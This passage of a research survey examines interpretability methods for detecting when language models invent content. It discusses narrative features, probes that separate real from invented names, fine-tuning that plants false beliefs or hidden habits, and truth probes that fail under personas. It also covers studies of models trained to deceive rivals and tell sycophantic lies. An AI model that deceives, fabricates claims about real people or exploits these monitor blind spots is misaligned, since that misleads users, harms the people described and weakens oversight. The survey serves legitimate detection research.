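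A better test would have a model write freely about obscure real people, with its story features intact and then ablated, and count the false claims in each case. Counting them matters because ablation might change only the style of a falsehood. It turned the bicycle story into a repair guide, and it might similarly turn the mayor's confession in a dark office into a plain statement that she resigned over a conflict of interest, which would be just as unsupported and harder to notice.

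*H-Neurons* (2025) compares neuron activity during faithful and hallucinated responses, and finds that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict accurately whether it will hallucinate. Nobody appears to have checked how many of these neurons are also involved in storytelling. A large overlap would support the link between hallucination and storytelling. If the overlap is small, a monitor probably needs a separate signal for each.

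### What the features respond to

Selecting features by their correlation with narrativity also picks out features for anything that usually accompanies stories. One of the selected Gemma features, automatically labeled "punctuation and sentence endings", has a correlation of 0.86. Llama has a similar feature at 0.81, and GPT-2 has one at 0.72.

Averaging over tokens may explain how such features qualify. A feature that is active only at full stops will have an average about three times as high in a passage of ten-word sentences as in one of thirty-word sentences, whatever the passages are about. Contracts and court decisions, which NarraDetect counts as non-narrative, tend to have long sentences. A monitor built on this feature could therefore mistake a news bulletin written in short sentences for storytelling.

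A feature's label can also be misleading. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features and their automatically generated descriptions, labels one GPT-2 feature "references to nonfiction and fiction genres". The feature most strongly promotes the token "fiction" and is active on only about one token in 12,500, so it probably responds to mentions of the genre, which seldom appear in a novel, rather than to storytelling itself.

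The same problem occurs in research on reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature that responded to technical vocabulary such as "cube" and "category", although it had appeared to track formal problem-solving. The feature was equally active on descriptions of objects and artwork that used those words.

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, trained a model on about 6,000 public-domain books and then searched the 82,944 features of a sparse autoencoder for recurring techniques of fiction. They changed the activity of each candidate and measured the effect on a choice between two next words, one of which fitted the proposed technique. They also read the passages in which each candidate was active. Six features or groups of features remained after these checks.

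The strongest feature appeared in passages that raise the stakes through danger or hard choices. Its average support score was 0.847, so removing it cut the odds of the fitting word over the alternative by a factor of about 2.3. Its effect was largest when the choice was between "conflict" and "peace". A feature for immediate threats scored 0.527. The others were much weaker, and one associated with secrets and uncanny clues supported the expected word in only 44% of its tests. Even the strongest feature is a doubtful sign of invention, because accurate reports from a war zone also describe danger and conflict.

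The controls in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) would help show whether a narrative signal is more than a sum of such cues. The study trained probes to recognise three kinds of reasoning, but the examples of each kind came from different datasets, so it also trained an identical probe to predict the dataset. As a second control, it predicted the activations from the question format, such as the number of answer options, subtracted that prediction and tested the probes on the remainder. If a probe's accuracy falls to chance on the remainder, the probe was detecting the format.

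NarraDetect has the same weakness, since its narrative and non-narrative passages come from different genres. An equivalent check would subtract from the activations whatever sentence length, quotation marks, verb tense and genre can predict, then test whether the remainder still tracks narrativity.

### From whole passages to single sentences

Liu and colleagues used averages over passages of about a hundred words, while the invented part of an answer may be one sentence long. They also did not build a detector, so there is no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate to assess. Other probes give some idea of how precisely one can locate a change using activations.

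A model's activations make it easy to identify what kind of writing a paragraph is, provided the kinds differ enough. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) had the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B write texts of five kinds: narrative, explanation, instructions, speech and code. Simple classifiers identified the kind of each chunk from the model's average activations, with an F1 of 0.98. On real web pages sorted into eight categories, including news reports, opinion and personal blogs, the best F1 was 0.71. Real answers that drift from reporting into storytelling are probably more like the web pages, whose styles overlap.

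Single words are harder to classify. Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, labelled 5,088 words and short phrases in the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as character, time, space, causality or "others". A probe on BERT's representations was right 94% of the time, compared with 47% for a control probe on random numbers. But answering "others" every time would have been right about 70% of the time, so the comparison with the control overstates how well the probe did. The causality class had only 25 examples, mostly words such as "for" and "therefore", and the study had no baseline that used only parts of speech.

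A detector's accuracy also depends on where in the text it reads the activations. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) used 25 pairs of short stories that were identical except for one passage. In one version of each pair, that passage made a later sentence inconsistent, as when a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. The team trained probes on six models to tell the versions apart. Probes that read the last token of the later sentence were right 80–96% of the time. At the end of the story, accuracy fell to 60–82%.

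When de Langis and colleagues asked the models to rate the stories' coherence, the ratings distinguished the two versions less well than the probes did at the critical sentence. Four of the six models gave the two versions average ratings less than one point apart on a seven-point scale. The activations evidently held information that the ratings did not reflect, though the probes may have picked up surprise more than incoherence. The result suggests that a monitor for slides into storytelling should check after every sentence, since a single reading at the end of an answer could miss a signal that was clear earlier. It doesn't show that probes can detect invention, because an invented passage can be perfectly coherent, as the one about the mayor's last evening is.

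A judge model can already rate narrativity from the text about as well as a trained reader, so reading activations is worthwhile only if it takes less compute or gives an earlier warning. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations reveal what comes next in a story. They had four chat models write 500 stories each. The models had 24 to 32 billion parameters, much larger than those in the ablation study. A language model marked 23,355 main events in the stories and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world. Probes then used the activations at the end of each event to predict the type of the events that followed.

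In every model, the probes beat a constant guess for at least the next four events. Predictors given only embeddings of the text so far were harder to beat, and the probes did reliably better than them only on the next event. The advantage there was 0.04 to 0.09, on a scale where a constant guess scored 0.43 to 0.47 and the probes scored 0.64 to 0.75. A stronger text-only predictor might close that gap.

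Jung and colleagues also steered two of the models with the direction that predicted changes between characters. In OLMo, adding the direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. In Gemma, both adding and subtracting it at high strength lowered the share, and much of the text broke down, although the probe had predicted events well in that model too.

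Every text in that study was a response to "Write a long story", so the probes learned to distinguish kinds of events within fiction. The same design could test for slides from factual reporting into storytelling. At the end of each sentence in a factual answer, a probe would predict whether the next sentence is invented, and its predictions would be compared with those of a predictor given only the text. The training labels would have to separate invented scenes from documented ones, or the probe would respond to true stories as well.

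## Does a model mark people and things as real or invented?

An invented passage often contains invented names, such as a witness, a company or a village that doesn't exist. If a model distinguishes such names from real ones, a detector could flag them whatever the style of the prose. Names can be real, famous from fiction, or entirely new to the model. Real names also vary in how familiar they are from training:

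| Name | Exists | Familiar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | Yes | Yes |
| Sherlock Holmes | No | Yes |
| Caldrin Opley, a name that researchers made up | No | No |
| The mayor of a small town | Yes | Often not |

The small-town mayor is the hard case because, like many of the people a false claim could hurt, the mayor is real but rarely appears in training text. A signal for existence would group the mayor with Marie Curie, while a signal for familiarity would put the mayor with the invented Caldrin Opley.

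### Asking "real or fictional?"

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, developed the "real or fictional?" test mentioned earlier, which turns the probabilities of the two answers into a score:

score = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

They adjust each probability for the length of the continuation, then average the score over seven wordings of the question and several system prompts. The names cover people, AI systems, companies, places and objects. Fifty are real, 49 come from fiction and 47 are made up. The team searched the web for the made-up names to check that nothing matched.

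Unmodified models distinguish real names from invented ones well. On a subsample of 40 names of each kind, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, gave real names an average score of 91%, compared with 6.5% for names from famous fiction and 5.7% for made-up names. The larger Llama-3.3-70B gave them average scores of 92%, 8% and 21%, respectively.

These figures are somewhat inflated because the team selected wordings and names that worked on unmodified models. They tried fifteen wordings and dropped eight, mostly because those separated real from invented names poorly. "In truth, X is", completed with "real" or "not real", didn't separate them at all. They also dropped five names that Llama misjudged, four of which were invented.

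Another weakness is that the score ignores every other way the model might continue. If "real" has a probability of 3% and "fictional" 1%, the score is 75%, although the model would almost always write something else. In practice, the two options together typically had less than 5% of Qwen's probability for four of the seven wordings.

Nutter and colleagues therefore also sampled full replies and had another model judge whether each one asserted that the thing exists. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.97, and the replies separated the classes even better. Qwen's replies treated 99.7% of real names as real, but only 0.9% of famous fictional names and 1.4% of made-up ones.

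Those percentages leave out replies that the judge marked as unknown, such as "not a widely recognized entity". Such a reply is the best answer for a name the model has never seen, but a forced choice between "real" and "fictional" doesn't allow it.

The real names were also nearly all famous, so the test partly compares familiar names with unfamiliar ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used a version with some less famous real names, including the English village of Ravenglass and the engineer Emily Roebling. It paired each invented name with a real one of the same type, such as the invented mineral orrenite with olivine. The unmodified Qwen3-8B gave these real names an average score of 0.946, compared with 0.994 for a more famous set that included Toyota and Mesopotamia. The difference is small, but it is consistent with obscure real names being more likely to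 look invented. Neither study tested people as obscure as a small-town mayor.

### A probe for the same distinction

To check the model's answers, Nutter and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations. They used 1,600 true and false statements on unrelated subjects, such as translations, number comparisons and city locations. They then applied the probes to four statements about each name, including "X exists in the real world" and "X is fictional".

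The probes distinguished real names from invented ones, but less clearly than the question did. In the unmodified Qwen, real names averaged 76% and made-up names 45%, a gap of about 30 points compared with 87 for the question. The AUROC for separating real names from both kinds of invented name was 0.84 in Qwen and in Llama. The same probes reached about 0.95 in Qwen and 0.97 in Llama on ordinary facts from subjects left out of their training.

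Part of the problem is that only two of the four statements can separate a real person from a famous character. Of the other two, "X exists in reality, in fiction, or in legend" is true of both Marie Curie and Sherlock Holmes, and "X is nonexistent both in reality and in fiction" is false of both. This may be why the AUROC in the team's fine-tuned versions of Llama was 0.85 to 0.92 against made-up names but only 0.74 to 0.76 against famous fiction.

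### Fine-tuning can blur the classes

The test was meant to measure damage from synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, researchers generate thousands of documents that treat something invented as true, then train a model on them. They use the method to build test models with known false beliefs or hidden habits.

Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama on about 40,000 documents for each of four habits, such as putting animal welfare ahead of a user's request. The documents described an invented company, Nexus Research, and its AI model, PRISM-4. The trained models came to treat both as real, as intended, but they also became much more likely to treat unrelated invented things as real. The table shows averages for Qwen3-14B.

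| Names | Score before | Score after | Replies asserting existence before | Replies asserting existence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 91.3% | 91.5% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Famous from fiction | 6.5% | 52.8% | 0.9% | 30.3% |
| Made up | 5.7% | 60.1% | 1.4% | 58.2% |

Harry Potter's score rose from 1% to 55%, and the score for the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%. The sampled replies show a smaller change for famous fiction, so a score of 55% doesn't mean the model would call Harry Potter real more than half the time. For made-up names, the scores and the sampled replies give nearly the same result.

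Training probably didn't erase the model's information about who Harry Potter is. When the team put a marker tag at the start of every training document, average scores after training fell to about 26% for famous fiction and 28% for made-up names. The tag may lead the model to associate the invented world with one type of document, which would limit the effect of training elsewhere.

Another remedy was to train the base model, the version before assistant training, on the documents and then add the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. With this method, Harry Potter's score rose only to 25%. Nutter and colleagues suspect that the usual procedure interferes with what the model learned in its assistant training.

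After the fine-tuning, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 in Qwen but only from 0.84 to 0.82 in Llama, even though Llama's average score for made-up names when asked directly rose from 21% to 71%. Llama's activations still ranked real names above invented ones almost as well as before. However, the gap between the average probe readings for the two groups shrank from 29 points to 11, so an alarm threshold set before the fine-tuning might no longer work.

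Training a model on a single false fact can reduce the separation between its scores for real and invented names. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. Separation is the average score for real names minus the average for invented ones. On never-seen names, it fell from 0.938 to 0.620, because the average score for an invented name rose from 0.008 to 0.343. For famous fiction, it fell only from 0.992 to 0.925.

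Training on false facts may reduce a model's separation between real and made-up names less than training on documents about an invented company. When Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on five false claims, the separation fell from 87 points to 67, compared with 31 after training on the Nexus Research documents. The training also differed in other ways, which could account for some of the gap. A developer using such a test would need to repeat it after every round of fine-tuning, with names unrelated to the new training material.

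### Recognising a name can switch off declining

Whether a model recognizes a name also affects whether it answers at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They used the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, such as a film's director, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. They discarded the names in between.

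For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones:

separation = share of known names where active − share of unknown names where active

They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. To find features that worked across subjects, they ranked features by their lowest score among the four types of name and chose the top one. The best known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". The best unknown-name feature was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine".

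These features track whether a model is familiar with a name, not whether the person or thing exists. Ferrando and colleagues also tested them on 283 songs that came out after the models' training data ended. The songs are real, but they activated the unknown-name features more often and the known-name features less often. A real small-town mayor would probably activate the features in much the same way as an invented one, and Sherlock Holmes would probably activate the known-name features.

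The features also influence the model's behaviour. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma made it decline almost every question about unfamiliar names, and even a question about where LeBron James was born. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made the model decline much less often.

Strengthening the known-name feature could make the model invent facts. The unmodified model declined to give a birth date for "the player Wilson Brown", a made-up athlete. With the feature strengthened, it called him a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. On average, though, this intervention made the model only slightly less likely to decline. The steering was also strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the activations, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

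The unknown-name feature works partly through attention heads that normally carry facts from a name to where the model uses them. It makes these heads attend less to the name, so they carry less information from it.

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that leads the model to say it lacks information is active by default. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates known-name features, which suppress the circuit. The unknown name "Michael Batkin" leaves it active, so Claude declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, Claude quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

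The same failure can happen without any intervention when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Recognising the name switches off Claude's tendency to decline, so it writes a plausible answer. This is particularly likely for people whose names appear often but with few details. It could happen with Ilse Varnholt, the invented mayor, if many local news items included her name and title but little else about her.

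We don't know how the Gemma features respond to such people, because Ferrando and colleagues discarded names the model had learned only a little about. A slide also begins after the model has started answering. By the time the model invents Varnholt's motive, it has reported two true facts about her, so whatever would have made it decline to answer has probably lost its effect.

### Equal confidence about a real and an invented mountain

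A model can invent an answer without being less certain of it. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) gives an example from Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompts asked for the heights of Mount Cook, which is real, and "Mount Silverhorn", which isn't. Both prompts described the mountain as the tallest in New Zealand's Southern Alps.

Phi-2 gave the correct height of 3,724 metres for Mount Cook and a height of about 2,800 metres for Silverhorn, an invented mountain. Tuomi measured the model's uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Entropy was 2.14 for Cook and 2.36 for Silverhorn, too close to tell the real mountain from the invented one. It separated real inventors from invented ones more clearly, with values of 1.5 to 2.5 for the real people and 3.4 to 6.3 for the invented ones.

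The activations did differ between the mountains. Tuomi subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for a closely matched one, which removes most of what they share. The difference then goes through W, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each possible next token:

token scores = (h₁ − h₂)Wᵀ

The highest-scoring tokens reflect what is more strongly present for the first prompt than for the second, and the lowest-scoring tokens reflect the reverse. The tokens for Mount Cook included "volcano" and "climbers", while those for Silverhorn were only plausible numbers such as "1100" and "1200".

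The same happened with people. Nikola Tesla's name brought up "alternating" and "electric". The invented Ludvig von Vogelkirche brought up only fragments of his own name, although the model credited him with the first practical electric motor. The result held when the real and invented names had the same number of tokens.

Such a reading is closer to what a slide detector needs, because it reflects what the model has retrieved about a name and not just whether the name is familiar. But Tuomi chose the examples by hand from several hundred readings, most of them from one small model, and found no general "hallucination flag". The method also detects only what corresponds to the model's output vocabulary, so a missing word doesn't prove that the information is absent.

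A model can also retrieve words related to a subject without retrieving the fact in question. For example, "volcano" was among the words retrieved for Mount Cook, which is not a volcano. If a model invented Varnholt's motive, a similar reading might bring up "council" and "harbour", which are really connected to her, even though the model had no information about the motive.

### Can invented statements unsettle true ones?

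Invented material can also affect how a model judges true statements. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* tested this in 21 open models. It used true statements (for example, "The city of Surat is located in India"), statements from fiction (for example, one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean), and synthetic statements about names no model should have seen, such as the city of Norminsk.

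The researchers showed the model 100 fictional or synthetic statements, then asked it whether a true statement was true, false or neither. They counted how many true statements the model accepted without the added material but not with it.

For cities, the median model stopped accepting 51% or 53% of these true statements after synthetic material, depending on how the researchers constructed it. After fiction, the share was 27%, or 17% when the material included only statements that were true within their stories. For word definitions, the shares were also higher after synthetic material (49% and 67%) than after fiction (34% and 29%).

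These rates may overstate how much the models' judgement of the facts changed, because an answer of "neither" counts as a rejection. After 100 statements about places that don't exist, a model might answer "neither" because it predicts that the next place is invented too.

The study also relabelled fictional or synthetic statements as true and retrained a probe to see whether its boundary between true and untrue statements would shift. The boundary barely moved. Among statements that really are true, fewer than 2% ended up on the wrong side for cities, 4% for medical uses and 8% for word definitions. This result isn't directly comparable with the model's answers, though, because the probe used activations from statements that weren't preceded by 100 others.

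The prompting result is more relevant to a judge model checking an answer that has slid into storytelling. Reading the invented part could make the judge less reliable about the true part, so checking each claim in a separate prompt is probably safer. The true statements that models stopped accepting often involved rare terms or ambiguous names, such as Lima, the city in Ohio. Models may also stop accepting true claims about little-known people.

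### A real name in a false sentence

Even a test that perfectly separated real names from invented ones would miss much of the harm. In the example of the mayor, the true sentence about her taking office in 2018 and the false one about her promising a contract to a friend have the same subject, so a test that looks only at her name gives both the same score. Across pairs of true and false sentences about the same person, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

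Name signals could still help in narrower ways. A test might flag a name the model invented for the mayor's deputy. It might also flag a real deputy whom the training data never mentioned, so someone would have to look the name up before treating it as invented. An unfamiliar name at the start of an answer could also warn readers that the model may have little to draw on, so any specific motive or quotation that follows needs a source.

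Famous people would not trigger such a warning, but a model with hundreds of facts about Marie Curie can still invent what she said to her husband one evening.

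## What do truth probes measure when the model is playing a part?

To catch an invented quotation from a real person, a detector has to evaluate the whole statement, not just the name in it. Truth probes are designed to do this using a model's activations, and they work well on plain statements of fact. But many of them stop tracking the truth when a model plays a part, as it does when it slides into storytelling and writes as a narrator or a character.

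### How researchers find a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote simple statements from templates, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). They ran these through Meta's LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activations at the full stop, where the models seem to gather information about the whole sentence. Their truth direction is the average activation vector for true statements minus the average for false ones:

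θ = μ_true − μ_false

The further a new statement's activations lie along θ, the more likely the probe is to classify it as true. In the two larger models, a direction found on one subject often worked on others. For example, probes trained on number comparisons classified Spanish–English translations with over 95% accuracy.

True sentences are usually likely, so a truth probe might only be tracking likelihood. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negated statements. For plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and likelihood diverge.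 The truth probes therefore carry information beyond likelihood.

The evidence from steering is weaker. Adding θ to the activations for false translations moved the 13-billion-parameter model's verdict 85% of the way to its usual verdict on true ones. But adding the direction for likely text moved it 70% of the way, and truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the translations.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a truth direction might exist. In training text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict the next words better if it represents which kind the current text contains. If this is why the direction exists, it may partly reflect the kind of document a sentence seems to belong to, which is a concern for anyone using it on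 stories.

The first serious failure involved the word "not". Probes trained on affirmative statements often misjudged negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions instead of one:

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G tracks truth in both, while t_P reverses when the sentence contains "not". True and false affirmative statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. A probe trained on affirmative statements alone finds the sum. Applied to negated statements, its separation is proportional to

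(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if t_P is longer, it ranks them backwards. Training on both affirmative and negated statements isolates t_G. *Truth is Universal* reports that this correction gives 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on scenarios in which the model itself had lied, where ordinary logistic regression reached 79%. In a later discussion, the researchers accepted that t_G might still be a mixture of other features.

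### What usually accompanies truth

A probe can pick up anything that correlates with truth in its training data, and negation is only one example. In an ordinary conversation with an assistant, several things correlate with truth. Suppose a user asks the usual assistant whether the 1969 Moon landing was real or staged, then asks a model told to be a conspiracy theorist the same question.

| | Helpful assistant | Conspiracy theorist |
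|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Real | Real |
| The answer the model is likelier to give | Real | Staged |
| The answer that follows the instructions | Real | Staged |
| The answer the persona believes | Real | Staged |

A probe trained only on conversations like those in the middle column could be tracking any of the four rows. Marks and Tegmark deliberately left such cases out. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

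### Fifteen personas who contradict the facts

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly. It uses system prompts, the hidden text that sets up a conversation, to assign a model one of 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five are from the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five are from fiction, such as a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation, and five are from history, such as an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. The prompts describe the persona but don't specify its answers.

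Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered about 100 yes/no questions per persona in short sentences, once as the usual assistant and once in character. The team kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly in character, and one researcher checked every question by hand. That left 1,486 questions with six answers each, or 8,916 responses.

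The team defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, which is what the assistant says consistently when it has no reason to lie. To establish that belief, they asked the assistant each question five times and dropped any question it got wrong. Every false answer in the data therefore contradicts a correct answer that the model gave consistently.

They then tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. The probes differ mainly in their training data. A high AUROC here means a probe ranks answers that agree with the default belief above the others.

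Most probes did well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But this test is too easy, because all the true answers follow the assistant's prompt and all the false ones follow a persona's. A probe could get a perfect score just by recognising the prompt.

The harder test uses the same persona prompt for both answers. The probe reads the conspiracy theorist's prompt twice, followed once by a statement that the Moon landing was real and once by a statement that the government faked it. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with a further test of compliance in the last column.

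| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
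| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| The team's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two probes that had scored well fell below chance. The one trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest dropped from 0.862 to 0.438. The one from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) dropped from 0.901 to 0.328, so it ranked the false answer as more truthful in about two thirds of pairs. That probe reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The ranking may reverse because a flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is round has lied from his own point of view, though the team didn't test this explanation.

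The probes' failure in the harder test depends on the persona and not merely on inserted text. Half of the answers in that test are unnatural, since the model would not have written that the Moon landing was real while playing a conspiracy theorist. But when the team put the same pairs of answers under the assistant's prompt, where the conspiracy theorist's line is the unnatural one, the two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991.

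To find out what the probes were tracking, the team built three more tests, each of which sets truth against one of its usual companions:

- For likelihood, the model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, and after 16 rounds a wrong answer is much likelier than a right one.
- For the persona's belief, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.
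- For compliance, the model must give the value of 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. On the compliance test, all but one scored below chance on Llama, between 0.032 and 0.393. The exception scored 0.956, but it had ranked most answers backwards in the first persona test, so it's hard to conclude that it tracks truth. Brackets are a narrow proxy for obedience, and the results vary between models. The probe that scored 0.032 on Llama scored 0.989 on Gemma 3.

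### Training on forced wrong answers

The new probe in the last row of the table is an ordinary linear probe. Most of its training data are the familiar true and false statements about cities, translations and chemical symbols, in chat format. The rest are questions that the model is instructed to answer incorrectly. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies and label "Yes" as honest and "No" as deceptive.

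In these examples, the false reply is the obedient one, and the model gives it more than 99% of the probability it assigns to the two replies. A probe that tracked obedience or likelihood would get every example wrong, so training pushes it towards something that fits both the plain statements and the forced answers.

The team also added the changes one at a time, starting from the probe trained on plain statements. Under the persona prompt, reading the activations at the end of the turn instead of at the last word of the statement raised the score from 0.607 to 0.898. Chat format made little difference, and forced wrong answers then raised the score to about 0.976. On the compliance test, forced wrong answers accounted for nearly all of the improvement, raising the score from 0.105 to 1.000.

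The perfect scores on the confounder tests show mainly that the training worked as intended. The persona results are better evidence, because the training data contain no personas. The new probe also did well on the other models, scoring 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4 with both answers under the persona's prompt. On Gemma 3, though, the probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt did slightly better, at 0.934.

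Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 under the persona prompt, so something else must have lowered its score. The tests also cover only single questions with an announced persona. A slide into storytelling is unannounced, and Lampinen and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false can change over a long conversation.

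Fictional personas were the hardest for the new probe, and a fictional persona scored lowest on all three models with either arrangement of prompts. The British wizard from the Harry Potter world scored 0.892 on Llama but only 0.693 on Gemma 3 when both answers followed his prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training text describes such worlds at length and consistently, so facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

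That explanation seems incomplete, because the orthodox Party member from Orwell's *1984* scored 0.988 on Llama in the same test. The questions may also matter. The wizard has to say whether a winged horse is a living animal, and a yes could be a claim about zoology or a description of a creature in a book. The question "Does the Earth travel around the Sun once each year?" doesn't have this ambiguity.

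### Why a probe can score below chance

A score near zero is strange, because a probe that had found nothing would score about 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the cause may be the data used to train the probe, rather than the model hiding the truth or no longer representing it.

The argument uses a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give an ally the correct bit and a rival the wrong one.

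| Who asks | Secret bit (the truth) | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on conversations with allies, where the model behaves honestly. In those two rows the truth and the prescribed answer are the same, so the training labels would be identical for a probe of either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals the labels are opposites, and for any such probe

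AUROC as a truth probe + AUROC as a prescribed-answer probe = 1

Jayabahu rewarded the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 until it gave every rival false answers. Over three training runs, a probe trained only on allies averaged 0.006 at detecting the truth on rivals, which is equivalent to 0.994 at detecting the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them.

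Testing the probe on more allies would not have exposed the problem. Another experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B, compared two probes trained on conversations with allies under different system prompts. Both scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but on the same set of rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The main weakness of the game is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both allies and rivals was at chance through layer 16 of Gemma 2 and reached 1.000 deeper in the model, which suggests that the model computed the answer. But no model reliably deceived rivals in that version. Probes trained on both groups also had about twice as many examples as those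 trained on one. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains other researchers' failures.

The same logic applies to stories if the ally becomes someone who wants facts and the rival someone who wants fiction. In a factual answer, the sentence that fits is normally true, but in a novel, a sentence about Second Lieutenant Chase-White in his garden fits just as well. A probe trained only on factual answers has no examples that separate "this is true" from "this is what should come next". A high reading during a slide into storytelling might therefore mean only that the invented sentence suits the story.

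The remedy is to include cases where the fitting answer is false, as von Klinski and colleagues did. For slides into storytelling, that would require a collection of answers in which someone had marked where the invention began.

### Different kinds of truth

Models may have a general representation of truth even though probes fail so easily. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that they have both a general representation and separate ones for separate subjects. Its dataset contains true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts within fiction, where "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

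A probe trained on real facts therefore tends to accept facts from well-known fiction. Its score can't distinguish a correct answer about Tolkien's plot from an explanation of medieval history that has wrongly drifted into describing Middle-earth.

The same probes did barely better than chance on two other tests, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model tells sycophantic lies, dropping its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world.

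In the pretence test, the user expects falsehoods, so the researchers label a true statement as the lie. A probe that followed literal truth perfectly would score 0, and one that perfectly followed the user's expectations would score 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they did neither consistently.

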